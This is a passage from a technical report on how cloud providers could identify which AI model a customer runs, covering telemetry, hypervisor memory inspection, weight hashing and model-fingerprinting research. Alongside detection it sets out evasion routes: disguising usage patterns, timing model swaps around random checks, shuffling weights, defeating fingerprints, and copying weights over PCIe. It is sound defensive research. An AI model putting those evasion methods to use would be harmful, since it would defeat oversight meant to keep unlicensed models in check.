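The main obstacle to recognising more models is obtaining them. A provider can only record models that it can obtain, and an unlicensed model may well be private or stolen. The machine time is more manageable. To recognise 1,000 models on ten types of accelerator, each with ten combinations of software and settings, a provider would have to record 100,000 cases. At 100 two-minute recordings per case, as in Chaudhuri's study, this would take about 38 years of machine time, or a matter of weeks if spread over a few hundred machines.

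Even with a complete library, a provider would struggle to tell apart models that share an architecture, because telemetry mostly reflects the shape of a calculation and hardly reflects the values of the weights. Such models perform the same operations in the same order. If Cursor kept Kimi K2.5's architecture when it trained Composer 2, the two would look nearly identical from outside. So would Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model underneath. A customer could also fine-tune a licensed model into something its licence forbids without changing the usage pattern.

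One set of weights can also produce many different patterns. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists several causes of noise in such measurements, including inputs of varying length, different numerical precision, and the way compilers and schedulers arrange the work. A customer's routine update to the serving software may make the same model look like a different one.

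Training is easier to detect than unlicensed models because it involves a backward pass on any model or chip, while no comparable feature distinguishes licensed models from unlicensed ones. When Rahman and Tajdari left one accelerator model out of the data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on ordinary work stayed above 99%. However, a classifier trained on data from a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware.

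Telemetry may be more useful for checking what a customer says it is running. If the customer declares its model and software, the provider can run the same model under the same conditions and compare the telemetry. A clear mismatch would justify asking the customer about it. A match would show only that the customer runs a model of the same size and structure, which could be an unlicensed derivative.

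### How vendors and customers can blur the signals

Hardware makers have treated these findings as leaks to reduce. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers with sensitive work, such as those using MIG or confidential computing, should disable telemetry, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more it could safely expose. Gu and colleagues reported their finding to Nvidia in June 2025. Nvidia acknowledged it and asked for a three-month embargo, which it lifted in October. Gu's team also informed AMD, whose accelerators have a similar partitioning feature that the team had not been able to test.

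Disabling telemetry protects a customer from its neighbours, but it may also deprive the provider of the readings it would use for classification, which puts customer security at odds with a licence check.

Nvidia's caution has some support, because usage data can reveal more than the type of work. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" because they are collected without access to the weights or the data. But Fu and colleagues estimated a user's age from the power draw of a shared A100 that was running a known model with that user's writing in its memory. Their average error was 7.8 years in a controlled experiment, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the middle value. In a more realistic set-up, their average error was 9.6 years. The attack needed repeated requests and 1.2 million power readings over about seven and a half hours. Readings taken once a second would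 probably reveal less, but they may still reveal something about the user.

Customers can also distort the signals by slowing their work down, leaving machines idle at intervals or mixing in other tasks, but each of these wastes computing time they have paid for. Some of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tried on a desktop computer also raised the power used outside the accelerator to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall socket would detect this even when the accelerator's own readings looked normal.

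Hiding a model's identity is probably easier than hiding a training run, because the customer only has to make the usage pattern unfamiliar, not conceal a large, unavoidable amount of extra arithmetic. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest switching at random between slightly different versions of the model. Gu and colleagues suggest merging many short operations into fewer long ones, which takes considerable engineering effort. Programmers already merge operations to make models run faster, so a customer could make its model harder to identify just by optimising its software.

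## What root or hypervisor access would show

A provider that cannot identify a model from its power use or network traffic could look inside the machine, where the weights are. How much the provider would have to change to do this depends on the service it sells. Some providers already run the model themselves, while others have built machines whose contents their own staff cannot read.

| Service | What the provider can reach now | What it would have to add | What the customer would notice |
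|---|---|---|---|
| Managed endpoint | The model, because the provider runs it | A licence check before loading | A request for documents, at most |
| Container on the provider's operating system | Processes, files and main memory | A scanner that recognises models | Probably nothing |
| Virtual machine with its own accelerators | Main memory and many disks on Google Cloud; neither on AWS | A way to read accelerator memory, and on AWS a changed hypervisor | Nothing during a live scan; an outage if the machine has to stop |
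| Bare-metal server | Power, network and management hardware | A program inside the customer's system, or a restart | The program or the outage |
| Encrypted virtual machine | Only encrypted memory | The customer's cooperation | The request to cooperate |

### Managed endpoints and containers

With a managed endpoint, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, the provider runs the model and the customer reaches it over the network. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that inference takes place in an account that Bedrock owns and the model's developer cannot enter. Bedrock has to load a model's weights to serve it, so Amazon knows which model it is running without inspecting anything.

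Mantle, the newer software that runs Bedrock's models, gives AWS staff no technical way to access customers' data. A provider that loads the model can therefore identify it without being able to read the conversations. Some managed services also accept customers' own weights, and the provider could check those files once, when they are uploaded.

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs but shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. If the provider has root access to that operating system, it can see inside the container and needs only a program that recognises models. Many customers instead run containers inside virtual machines that they administer themselves, and the provider then has no more access than it has to any other virtual machine. In either case, scanning the files packaged in the container would not be enough to identify the model, because a container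 often downloads the model's weights separately when it starts.

### Virtual machines

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection service already performs something close to the inspection that a licence check would need. It reads the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor to look for cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software. According to Google Cloud, it scans each machine at creation and then every 30 minutes, without pausing the machine or installing anything in it. It collects program names, processor use and hashes of memory pages (the small blocks into which an operating system divides memory), and compares them with the signatures of known miners. At least once a day, it also makes a temporary copy of the machine's disk and searches the executable files for malware.

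The service is on by default in the premium tier of Google's security package, but customers can switch it off. A licence check would have to be compulsory. It would also need signatures for models and would have to search data files as well as programs, since weights are data.

Even then, the scanner would miss a lot. It cannot read disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages, and it does not support Arm processors, which Nvidia pairs with its accelerators in systems such as the GB200. Most importantly, Google's list of what the scanner analyses does not include accelerator memory, where a running model keeps its weights.

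Google's rules are stricter for staff access than for automated scanning. Google Cloud (2025) says that staff have no access to customer data by default, and that anyone who needs it must give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Acceptable reasons include customer support, outages, legal requests and occasional reviews for security, fraud, abuse or compliance. Customers can see many instances of staff access in a log and look for patterns. In Google's example of a review, an automated detector flags a machine for mining bitcoin, then staff confirm the problem and remove the malware. A licence check could also use automated detection followed by staff review.

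Microsoft's engineers likewise have no standing access to customer content and must request temporary access. Customers who have turned on Customer Lockbox can approve or refuse these requests, which expire after four days. The feature covers virtual machines and Azure's OpenAI service. But Microsoft does not ask for approval when it urgently needs to investigate a security or abuse incident, or when it answers an outside legal demand, so a customer running an unlicensed model could not rely on being able to refuse.

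AWS removed this kind of access from the design of its Nitro System. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the host, read the memory of a customer's instance, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Staff maintain the servers through a small set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes cannot debug a subtle fault on the affected server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

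AWS would therefore have to change the hypervisor before it could inspect anything, and it has recently made such a change harder. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component that controls all access to customers' memory on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. The rest of the hypervisor cannot bypass it. AWS has proved mathematically that, under stated assumptions, no unauthorised party can read a customer's private data during the core operations of starting, running and closing a virtual machine. To add an inspection tool, AWS would have to create a new way to access that memory and revise the proof to cover it.

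AWS created these obstacles and could in principle remove them. The verified component also runs only on Graviton5 machines, while most AI servers use other processors. But Saidi says AWS plans to open the source code and proofs to outside reviewers, who would probably notice if AWS added an inspection route.

A cooperative customer can already expose its disks on AWS. Google's malware scanner also works on AWS virtual machines if the customer subscribes to the top tier of Google's security package and enables the feature.

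### The missing view of accelerator memory

Providers also have difficulty with accelerators during routine maintenance. When Google Cloud needs to service a host, it normally moves the virtual machines on it to another host while they run, with only a brief pause. This transfers each machine's whole state, so Google's software routinely handles the entire main memory of customers' machines.

Google Cloud cannot live-migrate machines with attached GPUs, so they have to stop for maintenance, which it says happens about once every two weeks. Most GPU customers get 60 minutes' notice, but Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists only 10 minutes for the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra types. When a customer rents a whole accelerator, its driver runs on the customer's side, so the host normally has no ready-made way to save the accelerator's contents.

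The limit comes from the software, though. Nvidia also sells virtual GPUs, which the host's own driver manages and can share among customers. Nvidia's *Live Migration* describes moving virtual machines that use them between hosts with no downtime for the customer. Host software can evidently capture an accelerator's state when the manufacturer has built in support for this.

Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators and could write such software themselves. For Nvidia's chips, a provider would probably need Nvidia's help, because much of the driver software and firmware is proprietary. The driver records which part of the accelerator's memory holds which data, and an inspector working from outside the customer's machine lacks that record.

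### Bare metal and encrypted machines

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor. The provider could require the customer to install an inspection program, but the customer would have root access and could make the program report false results. The provider could also restart the server with its own software and examine the disks, but this would interrupt the customer's service and clear the accelerators' memory. The provider would see which models were stored but not which one had been running.

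*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, cites an attack called Hermes that reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording traffic on PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its accelerators. A provider owns this hardware and could fit a similar recorder, but it would need one in every server, running when the weights loaded.

Encryption defeats most of these methods. Google's scanner cannot read the memory of Confidential VMs because the processor encrypts it. Nvidia offers a similar mode for accelerators. Jain and colleagues explain that this mode encrypts traffic to and from the accelerator and blocks the hypervisor's access, but leaves the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, protected by access controls. An administrator could not read the weights there, though someone with laboratory equipment and physical possession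 of the chip might.

Jain and colleagues estimate the added delay at roughly 10 to 20%, and say that most inference today runs without this protection. Compulsory inspection could give customers who want to hide or protect something a reason to accept the delay. The provider would then have to either refuse to sell encrypted machines to large AI customers or rely on proofs from the customer's hardware.

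### Names, settings and files on disk

If the provider can read the machine, names are the easiest evidence to collect. A list of running programs might include vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, along with the command that started it, which often contains the model's name or folder. The customer chooses these names and can change them in seconds, so the provider can ask about a familiar name but can't infer anything from an unfamiliar one.

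The model's configuration file is better evidence. It lists features such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The serving program uses those numbers to arrange the weights, so a model with falsified numbers would usually fail to load. A customer could get around this by rewriting the serving program. Even an accurate file describes only the architecture, which many models may share.

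The weight files are the strongest evidence on the disk and the easiest to hash, because the serving program has not yet rearranged the weights. However, the provider cannot tell from a file whether anyone is using it. A customer could keep a licensed model on the disk and load another over the network, or delete the file once the weights were in memory.

### Recognising a model from main memory

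A computer's main memory shows what is running now. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an investigator could learn from a complete copy of it. The paper's tool, Zen, uses the copy to reconstruct the model's structure: its layers, their connections and the shapes of the blocks of weights. Zen then recovers the Python code that implements those layers, compares the structure and code with a library of known models, and picks the closest match.

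In one case, involving a model for a drone's camera, Zen linked 342 of the 59,054 functions in memory to the model. Zen identified the model as a modified YoloV5, an open model for recognising objects in images, with a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1. The researchers argue that renaming layers or adding dummy code does not defeat the method, because the model still has to call the standard operations that the accelerator provides.

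Zen matched all 21 models in the main test to the base model that the researchers considered correct. Seven of these were the library models themselves, so only the 14 customised versions tested whether Zen could trace a modified model to its base. Zen was never tested on a model whose base was missing from the library, and the classifiers that work from usage data were likewise never tested on models of unfamiliar origin.

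The researchers also tested Zen on a licence dispute. Ultralytics, the company behind YoloV8, offers the software free under an open-source licence and sells commercial licences to firms that do not want to follow its terms. The researchers used YoloV10, a legitimate extension of YoloV8 from Tsinghua University, as the suspect model. Its structure scored only 0.34 for similarity to YoloV8, but its code scored 0.92, and Zen found modules in memory with Ultralytics' name on them. This is good evidence that someone has reused licensed code.

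A match from Zen would be poor evidence of which licensed weights are running, because Zen ignores the weights' values when it compares models. Zen attributed Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 2, and Oygenblik and colleagues counted this as correct because the two share much of their design. But Meta trained Llama 3 as a new model and released it under a separate licence, so a provider relying on Zen would have looked up the wrong licence.

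Zen also needs unencrypted memory and a model that runs in Python. The researchers think they could extend it to C++ programs, but have not done so.

### Reading the weights from the accelerator

The only conclusive way to identify a running model is to examine its weights. They pass through main memory when a service starts, and the copy used to run the model is then held in the accelerators' memory. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered that copy with a tool called AiP, described in *AI Psychiatry*. AiP finds the model in the Python program's memory, follows the program's references to each block of weights, and reads the block from a snapshot of the accelerator's memory.

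The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, covering five kinds of network in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common programming frameworks for AI. AiP recovered every weight. When the researchers loaded the recovered models on another computer, each was exactly as accurate as the original.

This shows that someone with full control inside the machine can get the evidence, but not that a cloud provider could collect it unnoticed. The largest network had 94.6 million weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model, and the experiments used a desktop graphics card. The researchers copied the accelerator's memory using a feature of Nvidia's debugging software that stops the program.

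An inspector may not need to stop inference to copy the weights. Jain and colleagues cite another attack, TunnelS, in which software with driver-level access copied accelerator memory over the PCIe link while the link was idle, without interrupting inference. Because inference does not change the weights, an inspector could also copy them piece by piece over several minutes and still get a consistent result.

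Researchers disagree about how much a raw copy reveals by itself. In the AiP study, Oygenblik and colleagues say that blocks of weights run together in accelerator memory, so an investigator needs information from main memory to tell where each one begins. Jain and colleagues say the layout is regular enough to work out the layers, shapes and values from the raw bytes alone. A provider checking licences may not need to resolve this, because it could search the memory for sequences of weights from known models it already has on record.

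### Split, converted and rearranged weights

A large model's weights are split across several accelerators and are often not in their original form. The serving program may give each accelerator a slice of every layer, or put different layers on different accelerators. An inspector has to read the memory of all the accelerators and either learn how the program divided the model or compare pieces small enough that the division left them intact. If the model spans several servers, the inspector also has to find out which servers are running it, perhaps from the traffic between them.

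Number formats are a harder problem because customers often compress published sixteen-bit weights to eight or four bits. In a common eight-bit format, 0.1234 and 0.1241 could both become 0.125. The converted model behaves much like the original, but its bytes and hash differ. A provider that knew the conversion method could apply it to its own reference copy and compare the results. But serving programs use many methods, and some also rearrange the weights to suit a particular chip without changing their values.

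A customer could deliberately rearrange a model's weights. CloakLM, software proposed by Jain and colleagues, shuffles the weights and scatters them across accelerator memory so that a thief could not make sense of a raw copy. Jain and colleagues do not claim that it stops someone who controls the hypervisor or can read the record of where each piece went. A provider with full access could therefore get past it, but one that only copied the accelerator's memory might not.

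### Prompts and other data in the same memory

Access that lets a provider read the model's weights also lets it read nearly everything else on the machine. Main memory holds users' questions and the model's answers as plain text, along with passwords, encryption keys and the data of any other program the customer is running. Both forensic tools start by copying all of main memory.

Accelerator memory also holds conversations, in a less readable form. While a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, and someone with both these results and the weights may be able to reconstruct the text. An Nvidia B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory. If weights take up 125 gigabytes, the remaining 55 are mostly for these results. A full copy of the memory of eight such accelerators would therefore include up to 440 gigabytes of data irrelevant to identifying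 the model.

An inspection program could keep only hashes of the weights and discard the rest. Google takes a similar approach with its malware scanner. Automated systems process the memory contents, and Google Cloud says they analyse only what they need to detect threats. This approach limits what the provider keeps, but the program must still be able to read the other data, at least to determine that it isn't weights.

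### What it would cost to check a trillion-weight model

A model with one trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte, or 125 gigabytes on each of eight accelerators. Suppose an inspector can copy 50 gigabytes per second from each accelerator and one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes per second. The copying speed is a little below the nominal limit of a PCIe 5.0 link, about 63 gigabytes per second, and the hashing speed is roughly what a recent server core can reach with SHA-256. Neither speed comes from a test of model inspection.

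If all eight accelerators copy at once, copying takes 125 ÷ 50 = 2.5 seconds. Hashing takes 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 seconds on one core. SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so extra cores would not speed up a single hash of the whole model. Hashing each accelerator's share separately, on eight cores, would take about 63 seconds.

Hashing is therefore slower than copying. The accelerators together would deliver 400 gigabytes per second, and hashing at that rate would take 200 cores. The inspector could instead copy more slowly, or set aside a terabyte of main memory to hold the data until it is hashed, though the customer has usually rented that memory. Copying would hardly affect the accelerators, because a B200 can read its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes per second and copying would use less than 1% of that.

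Finding the weights may take longer than copying or hashing them. In the AiP tests, recovery took between 74 seconds and nearly six hours. All the PyTorch models took less than 11 minutes, and size was not the main factor. With one version of PyTorch, a network of 16.5 million weights took 74 seconds and one of 3.2 million took 92. Oygenblik and colleagues attribute the much longer TensorFlow times to how that framework organises its data. AiP is a research prototype that had no prior information about the model, so a tool designed for one serving program would probably be faster. The results still suggest that a first check would take minutes rather than seconds.

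Once the inspector knows where the weights are, repeating the check is cheap.

| How often | Data copied per day | Processor time for hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 1 terabyte | 500 core-seconds |
| Every 30 minutes, like Google's malware scan | 48 terabytes | 6.7 core-hours a day, or about 28% of one core |
| Every 10 seconds | 8,640 terabytes | 50 cores, all the time |

For a provider with 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight, a daily check of every server would take about 1,740 core-hours. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that would cost less than $90 a day, and even half-hourly checks would be affordable. The main expense would be building the access and maintaining it for every chip, driver and serving program.

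Spot checks should be enough for an ordinary public service, which runs the same model all day. A customer could try to avoid them by swapping models, so the checks would have to come at random times. If the customer ran an unlicensed model for one hour a day, one random check a day would have a 4% chance of catching it on any given day and a 72% chance within 30 days. Each swap would interrupt the customer's service while the new weights loaded.

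Checking every ten seconds would close most of that gap but would take up a large share of the server's processor. Hashing the whole model once and then testing random samples for changes would use less processor time. The model can be divided into 100,000 blocks of 10 megabytes, and hashing 1,000 of them takes five core-seconds. If the customer had altered 1% of the blocks, the chance of missing every altered one would be about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 23,000. If it had altered only 0.1%, the chance would be 37%.

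Sampling would also miss a change that leaves the original weights alone. LoRA, for example, fine-tunes a model by adding a small number of weights, so every block of the original model would still match. One of the models in the Zen tests was customised this way, and Zen found 14 added pieces of code. An inspector would have to look for additions as well as alterations, which means searching the rest of the memory again.

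## Matching weights to a known model

An inspector with a copy of a model's weights still has to find out whose they are. The simplest way is to look for exactly the same numbers in a registry, which works for an untouched copy but fails for almost any altered one. Researchers have therefore developed model fingerprints, which are looser comparisons that can recognise a model after someone has changed it. However, fingerprints often cannot tell two versions of the same model apart, and a licence may cover only one of them.

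### Exact hashes and sampled blocks

The inspector could run the same kind of random block checks against a registry if it stored a hash for each block of a model instead of one for the whole model. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for a trillion-weight model in 10-megabyte blocks would be only 3.2 megabytes. If a fraction f of the blocks differs from the registered version, the chance that n random blocks all match is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1% and n = 500, that chance is about 0.7%. If only 0.1% of the blocks differed, the inspector would need to check about 5,000 to be as likely to find a mismatch.

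The formula gives the chance of overlooking a change. Recognising the model takes far fewer blocks than detecting a change, because two separately trained models would not share 10 megabytes of weights by accident. Unless the matching block is trivial, such as a long run of zeros, a single match is strong evidence that the customer's model contains part of the registered one, or that both contain part of the same older model.

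Hashing fails once somebody trains the model further. A 10-megabyte block holds 5 million two-byte weights, so even if fine-tuning altered only one weight in a million, scattered at random, more than 99% of the blocks would change and no longer match their original hashes. Nearly all the original weights would remain, and the model would behave much as before. Compression changes every hash too, although it takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model and adds no capabilities.

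### Measuring similarity from samples

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) replaces the hash with a measure of similarity. The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

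Weight matching works well on compressed models. The tool compared a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open model, with the original and found a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. It first had to turn the samples back into ordinary numbers and undo a reordering of rows introduced by the conversion software.

In a test on models whose makers had documented their origins, the tool named the right parent for all 13 derived models and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. It was less reliable at identifying how a model had been changed. It labelled one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 a compressed copy, because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the similarity was still 0.9998. Rounding weights to four bits or fewer changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does. A provider could then know the parent but not whether the customer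 had trained it further, which might determine whether the parent's licence still applies.

Some models have several parents, because developers can merge models by taking roughly a weighted average of their weights. The same samples can reveal the proportions. The maker of Monarch-7B published its proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. A provider would have to look up three licences for such a model. The calculation is reliable only if the list of candidates includes the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the calculation assigned 44% to a grandparent.

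### Comparing weights after heavy modification

Sampling at fixed positions stops working if someone reorders the weights, and long further training can also gradually remove the similarity. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a comparison designed for these cases. It relies on the fact that anyone who rearranges one part of a model without changing the outputs has to rearrange other parts to match.

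1. The method starts with the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token the model knows. It keeps only the tokens that both models share.
2. It compares every column of one table with every column of the other and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. This reveals whether somebody has reordered the columns or flipped their signs.
3. It applies the same reordering to two sets of matrices in each layer, the "query" and "key" weights, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another.
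4. It compares these matrices using a measure that ignores rotation and rescaling, and averages the results over all layers.

One comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card. The researchers tested 60 pairs of a base model and a derivative, ten for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning (removing parts of a model), and "upcycling" into a model with several alternative sub-networks. They also tested 90 pairs of unrelated models. The scores separated the two groups perfectly. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, while most ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 99%. The method also recognised Qwen2.5-Coder as a derivative despite its 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. HuRef, an older method of comparing weights, found almost no similarity in that case.

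The margin was much narrower for one heavily pruned model, a Llama cut from 8 billion weights to about 1 billion. Its similarity, calculated from the published figures, was only about 4%. The six modifications did not include compression, although models in service are often compressed.

*SELF* (2025) similarly uses properties of the attention weights that stay the same when the weights are rearranged. It recognised six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, some of which HuRef's measures missed.

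These methods compare the values of the weights and not just the design, so they can avoid Zen's mistake of attributing Llama 3 to Llama 2. But all the researchers worked from published model files. An inspector working from accelerator memory would first have to reassemble the weight matrices.

### Comparing activations

A second family of fingerprinting methods runs the model and records its activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. The best-known early method, REEF, runs two models on the same 200 texts and measures how similar their activations are. It rarely misses a derivative, but it also matches unrelated models.

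*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found two causes of the high similarity REEF reports between unrelated models. The first is statistical. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, REEF's measure gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. The same seven averaged 0.46 when all their weights were reset to random values, so much of the resemblance seems to come from the second cause, training. Models that learn similar tasks from similar data end up with similar activations.

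Their own method, TrFP, measures how activations change as they pass through the model. For each of 200 texts, it records the last token's activation after every layer and calculates three numbers: how much the layer changed the activation relative to the activation's size, how that amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activation has moved from its starting point. It puts these numbers on a common scale and compares them with a registered model's at corresponding depths. An average similarity of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

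The researchers tested six methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from seven model families. TrFP classified every pair correctly. REEF matched every pair, including the 672 unrelated ones. Two newer activation methods, CREF and AttnDiff, wrongly matched 97.9% and 71.4% of the unrelated pairs. The fixed threshold of 0.5 partly explains these high figures, but REEF would still have performed poorly with a better threshold. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it found only 30% of derivatives when they set the threshold to allow 1% false matches.

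Models' average similarity to their parent, as measured by TrFP, was over 0.99 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after compression and 0.81 after merging. Tang and colleagues did not compare TrFP with AWM. The models in the main test had at most about 14 billion weights.

A TrFP fingerprint is small, at about 0.14 megabytes for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But to calculate one, a cloud provider would have to run the customer's model on the chosen texts, either by copying out the whole model and running it elsewhere or by inserting the texts into the customer's service and recording what happens inside. The method also depends on keeping the texts secret, so developers could not calculate fingerprints for their own private models. To register a private model, a developer would have to give the registry either the weights or supervised access to a running copy.

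### Testing whether two models were trained independently

A similarity score alone does not measure how likely a match is to be a coincidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) address this by testing the assumption that two models started from separate random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, which can be consistently renumbered without changing the model's output. Chance at the start of training largely decides which unit ends up with which function. The test pairs each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, choosing the pairing that works best overall. The pairing is random if the models are unrelated, so unit 1 might go with unit 7,204, but if one model descends from the other, units usually pair with those of the same number. The test converts the agreement between the two models'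 numbering into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much agreement between unrelated models. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

The researchers ran this test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, but found no link between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

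This suits a registry because the provider can choose the false match rate in advance. If it compares each customer's model with 10,000 registered ones and accepts one false match per million customers, it can set the threshold at 10⁻¹⁰ and still recognise relatives as clear as these. The guarantee requires the registered model to have been trained in an ordinary way, but it holds however the customer's model was trained.

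A customer can defeat this version by renumbering the units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second one. Each unit combines two signals, and any renumbering has to move both together. The second test pairs the two models' units twice, once for each signal, and checks whether the pairings agree. It works across different architectures, and the researchers used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in two smaller models. They also replaced a single layer of a derivative with a newly trained substitute, repeating this for each of the 32 layers, and the test still recognised the derivative every time.

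The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. One of the four results was 0.027, which would count as a match at the common 5% threshold. A provider would need a much stricter threshold, which could still detect related models because their values are so small.

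Other researchers look for traces of a model's random starting weights. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), these traces survived further training on children's stories or computer code. They also distinguished a model's descendants from models that had different starting weights but the same later training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, warn that most earlier evaluations may give a false sense of safety because they used fine-tuned models, whose origins are comparatively easy to detect.

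### Comparing answers

A behavioural fingerprint uses only what a model writes. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often both models produce the same one. Any two models will agree sometimes, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

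In tests on over 600 models from Hugging Face, the method found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of its matches were right. In the larger of the two test sets, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. Where derivatives are rarer, a larger share of the matches would be wrong. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models that licensing proposals are meant to cover.

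The errors come partly from the choice of controls. If the suspect and the supposed parent are both medical models and the controls are general ones, the suspect and parent will agree unusually often even if they are unrelated. If a control is itself a relative of the parent, it can hide a real match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which returns a set of possible ancestors that includes all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. A provider would then have to check the licence of each.

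### How far to trust the false match rates

| Method | What it needs | Related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 pairs |
| AWM, Zeng and colleagues | Embedding table and attention weights | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 pairs |
| TrFP, Tang and colleagues | Activations on 200 secret texts | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 pairs |
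| Independence test, Zhu and colleagues | Weights or activations | 69 of 69 | Set in advance by the threshold |
| Provenance test, Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to random prompts | 80 to 90% | 5 to 10% of reported matches |

Finding no false matches in a small test is weak evidence that a large registry would produce few. If the false match rate were 1%, comparing one customer's model with 1,000 registered models would produce about ten false matches. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as about 3% after 90 independent trials with no errors, and about 0.4% after 672. The trials here were not independent, because AWM's 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models and TrFP's 672 from seven families. The wide gap between related and unrelated scores suggests that the true rates are lower than these limits, but only a much larger test could confirm it.

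A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. In a July 2025 dispute, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and suggested that Huawei had built its model on Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. The score is high, since unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. But Zeng and colleagues found that the same kind of measure detected only 75% of derivatives at a 1% false match rate. A result like this would justify asking questions, but a provider would need stronger evidence to cut off a customer.

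Deliberate disguise is harder to assess than ordinary modification. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues that defeated several fingerprints previously thought robust, and they do not claim that their own method withstands large-scale retraining. Tang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything about their method except the secret texts. The attacker's model still matched its parent, and stronger attempts to hide the link made the model work worse. They tested only two small models and say that stronger attacks need study.

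Zeng and colleagues consider fingerprints based on a model's answers the most fragile, because further training or even a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can alter them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a shared test set for such methods. It contains 149 models and variants, including some that were fine-tuned, merged or given different system prompts.

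Using several methods together would help, because a customer would have to defeat all of them. Comparing the results may also show how the weights were altered. If the weights look unrelated in their present order but match on measures that ignore order, somebody has probably rearranged them.

Combining fingerprints does not let a provider tell versions of a model apart. A method that scores a fine-tuned model at 0.999 against its parent will score a permitted version and a forbidden one about the same. The provider would need a fingerprint to find the model family and then an exact hash to identify the version, which works only if that version is in the registry.

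### Querying the running service

If the customer offers its model to the public, the provider can sign up as an ordinary user and ask it questions, without access to the machine. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a company advertises one model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. Here, the provider would be testing its customer's claim to be running a licensed model.

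Asking the model its name is the weakest test. A model's reply usually includes only a family name and a developer, and a system prompt can include an instruction to give different ones. Models' answers to questions about their own size or compression were correct less than 5% of the time.

Writing style is more informative. A classifier trained on text samples can recognise different models about 98% of the time, and larger and smaller models from the same family about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their compressed versions, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Scores on standard exams did not help much either. For example, Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% on one exam and its compressed version averaged 77.8%.

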